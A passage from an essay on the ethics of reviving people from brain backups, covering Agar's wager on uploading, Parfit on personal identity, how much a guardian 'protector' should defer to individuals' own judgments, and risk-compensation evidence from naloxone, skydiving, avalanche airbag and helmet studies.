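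Agar compares four outcomes without trying to show that Searle is right. Someone who refuses to upload survives whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, with whatever improvements a biological brain allows. Someone who uploads gets much greater powers if Kurzweil is right, but dies if Searle is. Agar supposes that a person is 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right. He thinks the remaining 20 per cent of doubt, or even less, is enough to make uploading a bad bet.

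Agar's conclusion depends on the possible loss being large and the possible gain being modest. He expects medicine to extend biological lives enormously before uploading becomes possible, so people who face the choice will have centuries to lose. He thinks they would gain less than it seems, because most of what they want, such as health, new languages and skill at bridge, won't require uploading. He compares superintelligence to a prize of $100 million, which most people wouldn't value a hundred times as much as $1 million. He makes an exception for the terminally ill, for whom uploading might be rational because they would soon die anyway.

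The abstract of Neil Levy's reply, *Searle's Wager*, objects that we can't live by a rule against doing anything that might entail death, because too many ordinary actions would break it. As the philosopher John Danaher recounts in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the size of the probability matters but argued that it is large enough. He said you should take seriously the possibility that informed and sincere people who disagree with you are right. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a small sum of money if your philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take the bet. Danaher complains that this example only restates the wager in a more general form.

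The complaint seems fair, but the example shows that we can be confident enough in a belief to defend it in a seminar without being willing to die for it. That applies to the parachutist as much as to Kurzweil, though her bet is much smaller. In the expected-loss formula, destructive uploading is a danger with p equal to 1, because it always destroys the brain. With Agar's 80 per cent, V at 1,000 years and the same reliable restoration, the uploader expects to lose about 200 years, compared with about ten weeks for the parachutist, who needs the philosophy to be right only if her parachute fails.

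The wager also gives her no reason to refuse a backup. By the time the protector uses it, the fall has already destroyed her brain, so, like Agar's terminally ill patient, she can lose nothing by trying. The wager does count against treating the backup as a reason to jump when she wouldn't have jumped without one.

### If there is no hidden fact to be sure of

All this assumes that c measures her confidence in some fact. Parfit would have denied that there is such a fact. On his view, once we know everything about how the woman in the clinic resembles the parachutist and how the clinic made her, we know everything there is to know. Asking whether she is the same person is then like asking whether a club that closes and later reopens with the same name and rules is the same club. We can decide what to say, but there is no further fact to guess at. A commenter on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*,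 a forum thread about Agar's paper, similarly calls it "a fundamentally confused question" to ask for the probability that you will "really go on".

If that is right, nobody can be half sure that restoration is survival. But the number can still figure in the calculation on Parfit's view, because the parachutist may care less about the life of the woman in the clinic than about her own continued life. If she values it half as much, restoration preserves half of what she had to lose, and her expected loss from the jump is again about six months. The number then measures how much she values that life. She can change her mind about it, but she can't find out she was wrong the way she might find out that a vault was empty.

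This would also rule out a million unnoticed deaths, because on Parfit's view there is no further fact about those people that everyone has missed.

Two reasons for doubt remain. First, Parfit may be mistaken, and someone only fairly convinced by him should still allow some chance that there is a hidden fact about identity and that it means she would not survive. Second, Parfit's argument doesn't remove Agar's question of whether a restored mind would be conscious, which seems to have a true answer even if the question of identity has none. A parachutist who doubts that computers can feel could reasonably ask the protector to restore her in a biological body.

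### Whose estimate should count

A parachutist might put c at 0.9 while a protector puts it at 0.1. Her expected loss from the jump would then be about five weeks by her estimate and about eleven months by the protector's. A protector that tries to prevent large losses has to decide which estimate of c to use.

The protector should use its own estimate of r, the probability that restoration works. How often restoration works is an ordinary fact, the protector has the records, and the person it protects has no special claim to be right about the state of the vaults. If she thinks restoration never fails when it actually fails one time in ten, even a soft paternalist would stop her long enough to explain.

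The protector has no such records for c, because restored people would claim to have survived whether or not they had. It might be a much better philosopher than she is. Agar allows that a vastly more intelligent mind might solve such problems, though he thinks people will have to decide about uploading before one exists. But she couldn't check the protector's reasoning, and a protector that keeps the backups may have its own reasons for wanting people to trust the backups.

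An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares Agar's wager with arguments about moral risk, such as the argument that someone unsure about the moral status of a foetus should avoid abortion because a mistake would be so serious. A cautious protector could similarly reason that if restoration isn't survival, letting her jump may kill her, whereas stopping her only deprives her of a jump. But this reasoning would justify a ban whenever the protector had a small doubt, and philosophical doubts are easy to find. It also leaves out the possible mistake of restricting millions of adults for centuries because of a false theory.

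The stronger case is for letting her own estimate of c decide whether she may jump. If Parfit is right, c describes what she cares about, and she is the authority on that. If he is wrong, c describes a belief about what happens to a person after death, and liberal societies usually leave such beliefs to the individual. In Malette's case, the Ontario court awarded damages without asking whether Malette's beliefs about blood and resurrection were true. A hard paternalist would correctly reply that respecting a belief doesn't make it safer to act on. But to stop her, he would need much more confidence in his own metaphysics than the philosophers' answers support.

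The same rule protects people who trust restoration less than the protector does. Suppose a climber who puts c at 0.1 is injured on a ledge. Rescuing her would be difficult, while restoring her from this morning's backup would be easy. A protector sure of its theory might let her die, wake her in the clinic, and believe it had done her little harm. But by her own estimate, it would almost certainly have let her die for good, so it should send the rescue.

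## Whether people take more risks when harm can be undone

A backup lowers what the parachutist can expect to lose from one jump, but it may also change how she behaves. She might jump more often, jump in worse weather or pack her parachute with less care. If enough people did this, revival would leave them no safer than before.

Psychologists call this risk compensation, which means responding to a safety gain by taking more risk, so that some or all of the gain is lost. A driver might corner faster, for example, because he has better brakes. Economists often speak of moral hazard, an insurance term for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the cost, as when a driver leaves his car unlocked because the insurer would replace it. Revival could encourage both, since it makes a death less serious and the protector pays for the new body.

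### Partial, full and more than full compensation

Suppose a new device halves a climber's chance of dying in any given situation, and that 100 climbers a year died before it existed (an invented figure). If nobody changes how they climb, 50 die. If climbers take 50% more risk, 75 die, so half of the gain is lost. This is partial compensation. If they take twice the risk, 100 die, which is full compensation. If they take three times the risk, 150 die, which is more than before the device existed. In general, if a device divides the loss from each risk by some number, people cancel the benefit when they multiply their risk-taking by the same number.

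The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had compensated almost fully for the safety features that the law had begun to require in new cars, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these features. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had increased.

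Later studies of cars had mixed results. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) cites Cohen and Einav, who found that any extra risk-taking due to seat belts was small compared with the protection the belts gave, and Cohen and Dehejia, who found that car insurance caused a large increase in road deaths. Like revival, insurance makes up for loss after a crash rather than preventing the crash. But it pays for the car and can't replace the driver, so drivers still have a strong reason to be careful.

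The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. He thought that each of us accepts a certain level of risk and adjusts our behaviour to stay near it, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. On this theory, we should normally expect full compensation, and only a change in the level of risk people accept will make them safer for long. Wilde's best-known evidence came from a taxi company in Munich that fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes. Over three years, those cars had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers braked harder and took corners more sharply.

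Wilde's theory does not easily explain the long-term fall in American road deaths, from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1970 to about 12 in 2023. He could say that Americans came to accept less risk over those years. But if the accepted level can change whenever the death rate does, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

If Wilde were right about revival, the effect of a backup on people's behaviour would depend on which kind of risk they hold constant. Someone who kept her chance of permanent death constant could take far more risks once she had a backup, while someone who kept her chance of a painful accident constant would hardly change her behaviour.

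### A drug that revives people

An opioid overdose can kill by stopping a person's breathing. Naloxone, which a bystander can give as an injection or a nasal spray, blocks the opioid and can restart breathing. Reversing an overdose this way is the closest thing to revival that researchers have studied on a large scale, because it saves people who would otherwise have died. It is still rescue rather than revival from a backup, because the same brain recovers.

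Naloxone also does not guarantee survival. *The Significant Impact of Narcan Reversals on Overdose Mortality in Peoria County* cites a study of about 12,000 people in Massachusetts who received naloxone from ambulance crews. Of them, 6.5 per cent died the same day, and 84.3 per cent were alive a year later.

Americans used to need a doctor's prescription for naloxone. States relaxed this rule at different times, and the most generous laws let anyone get the drug from a pharmacy. Doleac and Mukherjee treated the staggered dates as a natural experiment. They compared what happened in a state after it changed its law with what happened in states that hadn't yet done so, a method called difference in differences. They focused on urban areas, mostly with data from 2010 to 2015, and adjusted for other opioid laws, police numbers and existing trends in each state. The method works only if the states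 would have followed similar paths without the new laws.

Doleac and Mukherjee found that opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15 per cent after the laws took effect, and opioid-related thefts by 30 per cent. Deaths from opioids didn't change on average, but they rose by 14 per cent in the Midwest. The increase in opioid-related theft was small in absolute terms, at 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents, and the study found no statistically significant change in theft as a whole.

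They proposed two ways naloxone could have these effects. It makes each use of opioids less likely to be fatal, which may tempt people to use more, or to use stronger drugs. It also saves the lives of people who then keep using opioids, and perhaps stealing to pay for them. The study measured the combined effect and couldn't separate the two.

Only the first channel is risk compensation. The second would operate even if nobody became bolder, including under guaranteed revival. Suppose each parachutist in a group plans to make a thousand jumps, with one chance in a thousand of dying on each. Without revival, about 63 per cent of them eventually die and stop jumping. With revival, they all finish their thousand jumps and die once each on average. The number of deaths rises by 58 per cent, although they all jump exactly as planned. A protector that saw this increase could easily mistake it for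 recklessness.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science*, objected to calling the second channel an unintended consequence, since keeping drug users alive is the purpose of the law. He was also wary of any argument in which a side effect outweighs the main effect. In the graphs from an early version of the paper, he couldn't see the jump in Midwestern deaths without the fitted lines. He said the evidence wasn't compelling, but he didn't claim that the conclusions were wrong.

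Others questioned whether emergency visits were a good measure. According to Jan Greene, a health writer, critics pointed out that anyone who receives naloxone is supposed to go to hospital afterwards, so visits could rise without any more overdoses. Doleac and Mukherjee had already argued that deaths should have fallen if bystanders were simply calling more ambulances. They also cited a survey in Baltimore in which people trained to use naloxone became less likely to call for help, which would make the visits an underestimate of overdoses. In *Reviewed Work*, the R Street Institute criticised the study for following the effects of each law for at most a year, because the people who most need a programme are often the last to hear of it.

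Doleac and Mukherjee answered early critics in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018). They said their results held when they adjusted for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They acknowledged that one could argue for earlier dates than the ones they had used in five states, but said the earlier dates gave nearly identical results.

The regional findings were less robust. When Doleac and Mukherjee left Michigan out of the Midwest, the rise in deaths there was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out Ohio cut the estimated rise in emergency visits to about 25 a quarter, compared with nearly 490 when they left out Nebraska. An effect that depends so heavily on one state may have more to do with that state than with naloxone. Rees and colleagues, using yearly statewide figures, found that the access laws substantially reduced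 deaths.

The final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept the main national findings. It also said that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction", but may do little to reduce overall deaths without other measures.

### Alexeev's re-examination

The health economist Sergey Alexeev then tried to reproduce the results and couldn't. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) reports that nobody can verify the origin of the Google search data that the original study used to measure interest in naloxone. He also says that the dates of the laws are incorrect and the statistical inference is invalid. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, Alexeev found that the hospital data lacked some quarters for fifteen states, and that the figures for ten states didn't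 match those in the original study. In the crime data, he found almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015, which doesn't fit the claim that they had risen.

Alexeev reran the analysis of emergency admissions using a triple difference. This design adds a further comparison, usually with a group or outcome that the law shouldn't affect, to remove the effects of other changes in the same states at the same time. His replication package (2025) covers 2005 to 2018, so it follows many of the laws for longer than the original study did. He found that the laws didn't increase emergency admissions. He told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero" and that there was no sign of moral hazard.

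Doleac and Mukherjee don't appear to have published a reply to him. They defended the law dates years before his corrections, so that defence can't settle whether the corrections are right.

The early critics' point strengthens his result. If naloxone sends people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home or died there, admissions should have gone up a little even without extra risk-taking. Finding no change therefore leaves very little room for risk compensation, provided the laws really did put naloxone in people's hands. Some of them may not have. Smart, Powell and colleagues, in *Investigating the complexity of naloxone distribution*, studied laws meant to get more of the drug to people through pharmacies, and found small and insignificant effects from those that dealt only with legal liability. We can't learn much about what people do once they have naloxone from a law that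 hardly changes who has it.

### What people do after they receive naloxone

A more direct approach is to follow the same people before and after they receive naloxone. In *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023) did this with 189 people in and around Melbourne who injected drugs and had received naloxone through a training course. After adjusting for changes in housing, income, treatment and other circumstances, the researchers estimated that participants injected 9 per cent less often after the training, with a margin of error from 31 per cent less to 20 per cent more. They also found no significant change in how often people used drugs alone, which is especially dangerous because nobody is there to help.

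The study is too small to rule out a rise of 15 per cent, the size of the disputed effect on emergency visits, but it makes a doubling very unlikely. Its results also fit the earlier research. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, reviewed the evidence for moral hazard. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues report that none of its five studies of heroin use found people taking more risk, though few of those studies adjusted for other differences.

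The psychiatrist Sally Satel has said that patients occasionally tell her they treat having naloxone on hand as insurance against an overdose. If a few patients take more risks for this reason, the effect could be too small to show up in an average.

Naloxone has two drawbacks that would discourage people from relying on it. People who have overdosed usually can't give it to themselves, so they need a companion who is awake and willing to act. It also puts them into withdrawal, which is so unpleasant that many are reluctant to use naloxone at all. A painless restoration by an ever-present protector would have neither drawback. So the lack of extra risk-taking among naloxone users is only weak evidence that parachutists with backups would stay careful.

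### A model of the break-even point

In *Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* (2025), Cai and Zychlinski model people as they become addicted to opioids, recover, overdose and die. They assume that 89.25 per cent of overdoses are fatal without naloxone and 12.5 per cent with it. People with naloxone would therefore have to take enough extra risks to overdose about 7.1 times as often before it stopped saving lives. For the actual rise in overdoses, they use the 15 per cent from the disputed studies of emergency visits. With that rise, people who have naloxone would still die of overdoses at about a sixth of the rate of people who don't.

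The first of those percentages is probably too high, because in the model every overdose without a witness is fatal. If only a quarter of overdoses were fatal without naloxone, and the figure with naloxone stayed the same, a doubling would be enough, though that is still far more than 15 per cent.

When Cai and Zychlinski let addiction spread from person to person in their model, someone whom naloxone saves may introduce friends to the drug, and some of those friends may die. Under certain conditions, a modest increase in access leads to more deaths, while a large one leads to fewer. This can happen even without moral hazard. With data for the United States from 2010 to 2019, full access is best in all four versions of the model. That could change if much stronger opioids spread and naloxone often failed against them. In one example without moral hazard, providing no public access is best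 if overdoses become nine times as common and 70 per cent are fatal even with naloxone.

That recommendation depends on the model's objective, which is to minimize overdose deaths. Under that objective, the early death of a drug user can look like a benefit if it prevents two later deaths. A protector with the same objective might decline to revive the most enthusiastic parachutists, because they will probably die again. This is a good reason for a protector to measure lasting loss instead of the number of deaths.

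### Parachutes, avalanches and helmets

Evidence from sports is closer to the parachutist's situation, although the safety devices involved prevent or reduce harm, and none reverses a death.

An automatic parachute opener deploys the reserve if a jumper is still falling fast near the ground, perhaps because she has been knocked unconscious. The first widely used electronic model went on sale in 1991. Vic Napier and colleagues argued that as these devices spread among American skydivers, fewer died from failing to open a parachute in time, but more died landing under one that was working properly. Many had switched to smaller, faster parachutes, which are more exciting to fly but make mistakes more dangerous. According to a well-known skydiving maxim named after the equipment designer Bill Booth, jumpers respond to safer gear by taking enough extra chances to keep the death rate the same.

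Annual deaths fit the maxim for a while. According to the United States Parachute Association, an average of 34.1 people a year died skydiving in the United States in the 1980s and 32.3 in the 1990s. The average then fell to 25.8 in the 2000s, and in 2023 ten people died in about 3.65 million jumps. So if skydivers' risk-taking ever fully offset the benefit of safer equipment, it didn't continue to do so. The openers also may not have caused the switch to fast parachutes, since better fabrics made those practical at about the same time.

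The parachute opener resembles a protector that catches people at the last moment. It also shows that people can shift their risk-taking to a danger the device doesn't cover. Restoration would leave fewer such gaps because it would cover nearly every way of dying. But a protector that could only rescue people, not restore them, would have a problem if jumpers moved on to dangers that destroy the brain.

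An avalanche airbag is a rucksack with a balloon that a skier inflates when the snow starts to slide, to help her stay near the surface. In *The Effectiveness of Avalanche Airbags* (2014), Haegeli and colleagues estimated that an inflated airbag cuts the death rate among people seriously caught in an avalanche from 22 per cent to 11 per cent. One airbag in five failed to inflate, most often because the skier didn't manage to deploy it. Allowing for this, the death rate among people seriously caught while carrying one is about 13 per cent. Carriers would have to get caught about two-thirds more often to cancel the benefit, which seems possible for someone who starts choosing steeper slopes. The study compared people who had already been caught, so it can't show whether owners get caught more often. An airbag limits harm during the accident, and it resembles revival mainly in that a skier might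 count on it when deciding where to go.

The evidence on bicycle helmets is more reassuring. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), a systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, covered 23 studies. Eighteen found no support for the idea that helmets lead to riskier cycling, three had mixed results and two supported it. In many of the studies, people in helmets rode more safely than people without them. That may be because cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, which could hide a small increase in risk-taking caused by the helmets.

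In a 2016 laboratory experiment, Gamble and Walker avoided this problem by assigning the headgear themselves. They told 80 people that they were testing an eye-tracker, mounted it on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and had them play a gambling game on a computer. The people in helmets took more risks, although the helmets couldn't protect them from losing the game. If the result is reliable, feeling protected can make people bolder even when the protection has no bearing on the risk. Of all these devices, helmets resemble revival least, because they only soften a blow and cyclists still have good reason to avoid being hit by a car.

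### How much bolder people would have to become

The same break-even rule applies to backups. Take the expected losses per jump from the example with a thousand years of life ahead and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Dividing the loss without a backup by the loss with one gives the factor by which risk-taking would have to rise to cancel the backup's benefit.

| Confidence that restoration is survival | Rise in risk-taking that would cancel the gain |
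|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000-fold |
| 99% | about 98-fold |
| 90% | about 10-fold |
| 80% | about 5-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |

A 5,000-fold rise is hard to imagine for one person. A jump a thousand times as dangerous is certain to kill the parachutist, so beyond that she can add risk only by jumping more often. If she made one jump a year before she had a backup, she would now have to make five a year without a parachute to lose as much on average. To match her old risk of permanent death, she would need ten such jumps a year, because restoration fails once in 10,000 attempts.

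A parachutist who thinks she has only an even chance of surviving through her backup would cancel its whole benefit by jumping twice as often. A keen parachutist could easily double her jumps in a summer. If she had no philosophical doubts but accepted the neuroscientists' 40 per cent chance that restoration would work, two-thirds more jumps would be enough to cancel the benefit.

In most studies, the reported increase in risk-taking falls between nothing and a doubling. The largest in the literature that Doleac and Mukherjee review comes from Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, who found that treatment more than doubled the number of sexual partners that people with HIV had, though this may be partly because they were well enough to have sex. A doubling would barely matter if revival were nearly certain, but would matter a great deal if revival were as doubtful as it is now.

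Risk-taking could grow much faster across a whole population than in one person. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 makes a jump like the parachutist's each year, and that half of all adults would do so if they had backups (these figures are also invented). Total risk-taking would then rise 5,000-fold without anyone jumping more than once. The total expected loss would be as large as before, but it would be spread across many more people. Instead of a few people each risking a thousand years of life, a great many would each give up less than two hours on average, in return for a jump they wanted. A protector that cares about what each person stands to lose could accept this more easily than one that only adds up the total.

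Risk compensation also has benefits. A driver who speeds up because of better brakes gets home sooner, and a woman who jumps more often because she has a backup gets more of what she enjoys. A defender of liberty would say the purpose of the backup was to let her do this.

A worse possibility is that people take more risks because they believe they are safer than they are. If the parachutist is sure that restoration is survival and she is wrong, the backup doesn't reduce her loss at all, and every extra jump it encourages makes her worse off. Drug users may face a similar problem when they count on naloxone and the heroin turns out to contain a much stronger opioid.

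Nobody has studied people who were certain of revival, because there have never been any. Every protection that researchers have examined leaves some chance of dying for good, so everyone in these studies still had that reason to be careful. People who respond little to a partial protection may therefore respond much more to a complete one. Video games suggest that behavior could change suddenly once protection is complete. A player who can reload a saved game will send her character off a cliff just to see what is at the bottom, though she might hesitate if she felt the pain of the fall.

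The studies are also short. Even a decade of hospital records can't show what would happen among people who had grown up with backups and had never known anybody to die for good. Parents teach children some of their caution, and they might stop teaching it. Or people might get bored with danger. A protector could learn more by introducing revival in different places at different times, as the states did with naloxone, and watching how behaviour changed. It would have to watch for decades, and it should expect the first volunteers to be unusually bold.

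### Costs that revival doesn't reduce

The break-even figures include only the risk-taker's own losses, so they leave out harm to others, such as Peltzman's pedestrians. If a driver with a backup takes ten times as many chances, he may put pedestrians in ten times as much danger. His own loss from a crash has fallen 5,000-fold, but a pedestrian without a backup has as much to lose as before, and one with a backup still hasn't agreed to the risk. The protector could deal with much of this by enforcing speed limits and keeping drop zones away from houses, without limiting the risks people take with themselves. It would have to be stricter than before, though, because drivers who no longer feared for their own lives would have one less reason to avoid a crash.

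A backup doesn't make a fatal fall less frightening or a fire less painful, so any increase in such deaths adds suffering. If people took a hundred times as many deadly risks, there would be a hundred times as many frightening or painful deaths. People also learn to be careful from pain, but a person restored from a backup loses both the memory and the lesson. A protector that worries about recklessness therefore has another reason to prefer rescue rather than restoration.

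Bringing people back also takes resources. A police major in Dayton, Ohio, complained that his officers had given naloxone to one man twenty times, and called it a waste of police resources. A protector might have far more resources, but they would still be finite. Suppose it can restore 1,000 people a day and 10,000 a day start to die. After a year, more than three million people would be waiting. Some of them would have died of a stroke without taking any risks. The protector could shorten their wait by restoring them before the parachutists, which would also give parachutists a reason to be careful.

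Rescue is harder to ration because an injured brain needs help within minutes. When a climber who doesn't believe that restoration from a backup would save her is hurt, the nearest team may be busy with someone who would have accepted it. The protector could ask people beforehand which kind of revival they trust and send its teams first to those who trust only rescue. Some would falsely claim to distrust restoration to get faster help, but they would also be telling the protector not to rely on their backups if the team came too late.
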